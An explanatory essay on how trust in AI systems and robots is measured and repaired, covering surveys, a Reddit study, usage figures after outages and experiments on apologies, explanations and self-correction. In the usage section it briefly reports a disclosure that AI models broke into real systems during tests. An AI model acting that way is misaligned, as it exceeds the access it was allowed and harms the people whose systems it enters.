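Asking people whether they view AI favourably or like AI companies doesn't really measure trust. Someone might view AI unfavourably because it threatens their job but still trust it to summarise a contract. People can also dislike a company and depend on its product. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders, yet many use AI regularly, including for questions about health and household budgets. ABC News'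 *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) also describes rising use alongside scepticism about the companies.

Answers may also depend on which use of AI people have in mind. Scribner (2026) reports in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* that sceptics become more trusting when they consider specific uses. So a general question about trusting AI can't show whether a customer would let an agent handle her refund.

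### What people write on Reddit

People also express trust and distrust unprompted. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, studied 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Human annotators labelled a sample, and an OpenAI model then labelled the whole collection. The model classed 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

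The small lead for trust is doubtful. The annotators agreed enough on 2,227 posts for the team to keep them, and they labelled 44% of these as distrust and 36% as trust. The team dropped another 463 posts on which annotators disagreed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between the model's results and the annotators', since the model labelled a far larger share of posts "neither" than the annotators did.

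Most posts were about whether AI works. Of the posts that expressed trust, about 95% mentioned competence and 11% integrity. Of those that expressed distrust, about 88% mentioned unreliability and 28% dishonesty. Personal experience was by far the most common reason for both trust and distrust. The integrity figures are weak evidence, however, because the models were bad at recognising integrity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored no higher than 0.3 for integrity in any of the main results, compared with up to 0.97 for competence.

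Pessianzadeh and colleagues define trust as a willingness to rely on a system, but some of their examples look more like satisfaction or annoyance. In one post labelled as distrust, a user complained that GPT-4 had become very slow and kept returning errors. The complaint was about availability, and the user was evidently still trying to use GPT-4.

### What usage figures leave out

AI companies have kept growing after well-known failures. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages that month. Tech.eu had reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT alone in October 2025. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

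Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, when it admitted that its own changes had lowered the quality of Claude Code. Growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, when it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. These figures, from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), don't show whether customers care about failures, because prices, new products and the supply of computing power also affect revenue.

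Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, eleven months after its cars blocked junctions in the San Francisco blackout. But Waymo has also been expanding into new areas, and we can't tell from the total whether passengers stranded that December used the service again.

New sign-ups can easily hide how many people leave after a failure. Suppose an AI company has 100 million users and a failure drives away 10 million of them. If 40 million people join in the same year, the company will report 130 million users, a rise of 30%. Without the failure, it might have had 140 million, but nobody outside the company can observe that number.

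People may also keep using a product they distrust because their employer requires it or the shop has closed its telephone line. Even a customer with a choice may find a bad agent worth trying. Suppose asking the refund agent takes her 2 minutes and phoning a clerk takes 30. If she thinks the agent has a 95% chance of settling her claim, trying it first will take 3.5 minutes on average, including the call she makes if it fails. If several failures cut her estimate to 50%, the average rises to 17 minutes, still well below 30. Trying the agent first would save her time on average as long as it settled more than about one claim in fifteen.

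This assumes that the agent's mistakes are obvious and harmless. If it sometimes paid her too little without saying so, she might keep using it but check every payment. Usage figures would count her the same as a customer who checks nothing, although she relies on the agent much less.

Better evidence would come from comparing people who experienced a failure with similar people who didn't. For example, the routing error of 3 September kept some users out of ChatGPT but not others. If it affected users more or less at random, OpenAI could compare how many in each group were still using ChatGPT a month later.

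Anthropic could try something similar with its August 2025 faults, but it would have to account for how much each person used Claude. If 1% of messages go to a faulty server, someone who sends 10 messages has about a 10% chance of being affected, and someone who sends 200 has about an 87% chance. Heavy users are probably less likely to leave whether or not they are affected, so simply comparing affected and unaffected users could make the fault seem to increase loyalty.

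No company appears to have published a comparison of this kind, or figures for how many customers it lost after any of these failures. It is therefore unknown whether the failures reduced use, or by how much.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Researchers have learned more about repairing trust, though mostly from people's ratings of robots. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan have run several of these experiments. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), asked 100 people to check boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. The robot brought ten boxes and got the third, sixth and ninth wrong. After each mistake, it did one of five things:

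- It apologised for getting the wrong box.
- It denied the mistake and said that something else must have gone wrong.
- It explained that the serial number had been wrong.
- It promised to do better next time.
- It stayed silent.

Trust fell by about one point more after each mistake without a repair than after perfect work. But the five responses did not differ significantly in how much trust people lost after any of the three mistakes. With about 20 people per response, the experiment could probably have detected only a large difference. Esterwood and Robert also counted every increase in trust as no change, so they couldn't measure whether a repair left people more trusting than before the mistake.

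Promises seemed to work better on people who already liked the idea of working with robots, but only after the second of three mistakes. The researchers looked for this effect after each mistake, so finding it only once is a reason for caution.

In a later experiment with 240 people, Esterwood and Robert again compared the four strategies. After three mistakes, none of the strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Full restoration is a demanding test, since an apology that recovered half the lost trust would fail it but might still persuade someone to keep working with the robot.

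Earlier studies gave mixed results. In their review, Esterwood and Robert found that a robot's apology repaired trust in three experiments, had no effect in three and made things worse in one. They later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that each included a group that received no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

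### Explaining an error or a choice

An average over many kinds of repair can hide differences between them. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if a partner says it made a mistake or took a risk on purpose. In a military computer simulation, 44 students played scouts following a partner who could supposedly detect buried explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half.

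The partner first guided participants safely past an explosive. A little later, an explosion a few metres ahead startled them but did no harm. On one mission, the partner then said it had advised them wrongly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

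| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner explained an error, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all rose. Benevolence and integrity almost fully recovered, but ability regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. When the partner explained a choice, only ability rose significantly. Integrity hardly changed, and benevolence fell further, presumably because participants had learned that the partner put speed ahead of their safety. These patterns were the same for human and robot partners.

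Every participant received an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one as the shock wore off. That wouldn't explain why benevolence ratings rose after one explanation and fell after the other. Participants' intentions also didn't clearly change along with their ratings. They were somewhat more willing to take the partner on another mission after it explained an error, but the difference wasn't significant.

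Reactions to Anthropic's two postmortems fit this pattern. Users were much angrier in 2026, when one of the causes was a deliberate choice. The two cases also differed in many other ways, so they are at most an illustration.

In the experiment, the explosion was the same on both missions and only the explanation differed. This suggests that a company that risked its customers' safety could regain more trust by blaming a faulty part than by telling the truth.

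### Machines that admit their mistakes

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether it helps if a machine detects its own mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which gave them false health information, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, an expert bot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page later corrected the information.

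All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern.

Sen and Lee conclude that Drew's credibility didn't suffer when it corrected itself. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because they didn't measure trust before the mistake and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. But Drew was seen as more credible when it corrected itself than when someone else did. A shop whose refund agent has misinformed a customer might therefore do better to have the agent correct itself than to publish a notice, at least after a single mistake.

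In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), a physical robot solved puzzles with 54 people and failed on purpose in three ways: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on. Sometimes it ignored the failure. Sometimes it apologised vaguely, saying that something might have gone wrong and asking the person to fix it if necessary. At other times it named the failure and apologised, and if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it corrected the problem itself.

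After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it gave either kind of apology than if it ignored the failure. After a freeze, neither apology made a significant difference. Freezing is the failure most like an outage, so an apology for downtime may repair less trust than an apology for a wrong answer. But the pause was short and the robot recovered by itself, so the freeze may have done little damage to trust.

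The vague apology did about as well as the specific one, even though the robot that gave it left the person to fix the problem. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 participants, so they could have missed a modest difference, but their results show no sign that people gave the robot much extra credit for doing the repair.

### When repair makes trust less accurate

If an apology works almost as well without a fix as with one, it can restore trust the system doesn't deserve. Kox's participants rated their partner's ability higher after it told them its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. Nobody had replaced the sensor, so the explanation was a reason to expect more explosions. Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, but anyone following the partner would also have depended on its sensor.

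Drew's users also inferred more than the evidence supported. One said that the bot "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but Drew had not learned anything. Sen and Lee had planned both the mistake and the correction.

Most repair experiments treat a higher trust rating as a success. A more useful goal is calibrated trust, which matches how well the system performs. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, use "overtrust" for trust that leads people to rely on a system inappropriately, and "undertrust" for trust too low for them to accept it.

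Suppose a customer assumes that a refund agent is right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. After a few wrong refusals, she lowers her estimate to 80%. What the shop does next could leave her in one of four positions:

| What the shop does | True accuracy | Her estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | Accurate |
| Apologises persuasively but fixes nothing | 80% | 95% | Overtrust |
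| Fixes the fault but doesn't tell her | 95% | 80% | Undertrust |
| Fixes the fault and gives her good evidence | 95% | 95% | Accurate |

In an experiment that measured only trust, the second response would score as highly as the fourth. But the second response leaves her worse off than if the shop had done nothing, because she may stop checking an agent that is still wrong one time in five. Esterwood and Robert's warehouse robot brought the right box only 70% of the time. If a participant had expected it to be nearly perfect, fully restoring that participant's trust would also have been a mistake.

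Repairing trust can still be justified when the agent itself hasn't been fixed. If an agent is right 99% of the time but a customer sees one of its rare mistakes first, she may decide that it is useless. Showing her its record would make her opinion more accurate. Kox and colleagues describe losing trust after a malfunction as a sensible response, but they also worry about people trusting too little.

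An apology can also commit someone to a fix. Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology, including accepting responsibility, resolving to improve, offering to repair the damage and following through. A refund agent can say it is sorry, but the shop usually has to correct the software and repay the customer. The customer can then judge the apology partly by whether the shop follows through.

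It takes more than one good result to show that a fault is gone. An agent that is still right only 80% of the time has less than a 5% chance of deciding all of 14 randomly chosen claims correctly. A customer may never make 14 claims, but the shop handles that many every few minutes and could publish the results. The shop would have to choose the claims at random, because even an unrepaired agent would produce many runs of 14 correct decisions among 10,000 claims. A sceptical customer might also want an outside auditor to check how the claims were chosen.

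Alternatively, the shop could reduce what customers stand to lose. It might promise to correct any wrongful refusal within a day and pay the customer £20. A customer could then sensibly use the agent even if she still thinks it is wrong one time in five. None of these repair experiments offered people compensation, so they didn't test whether compensation works better than an apology.
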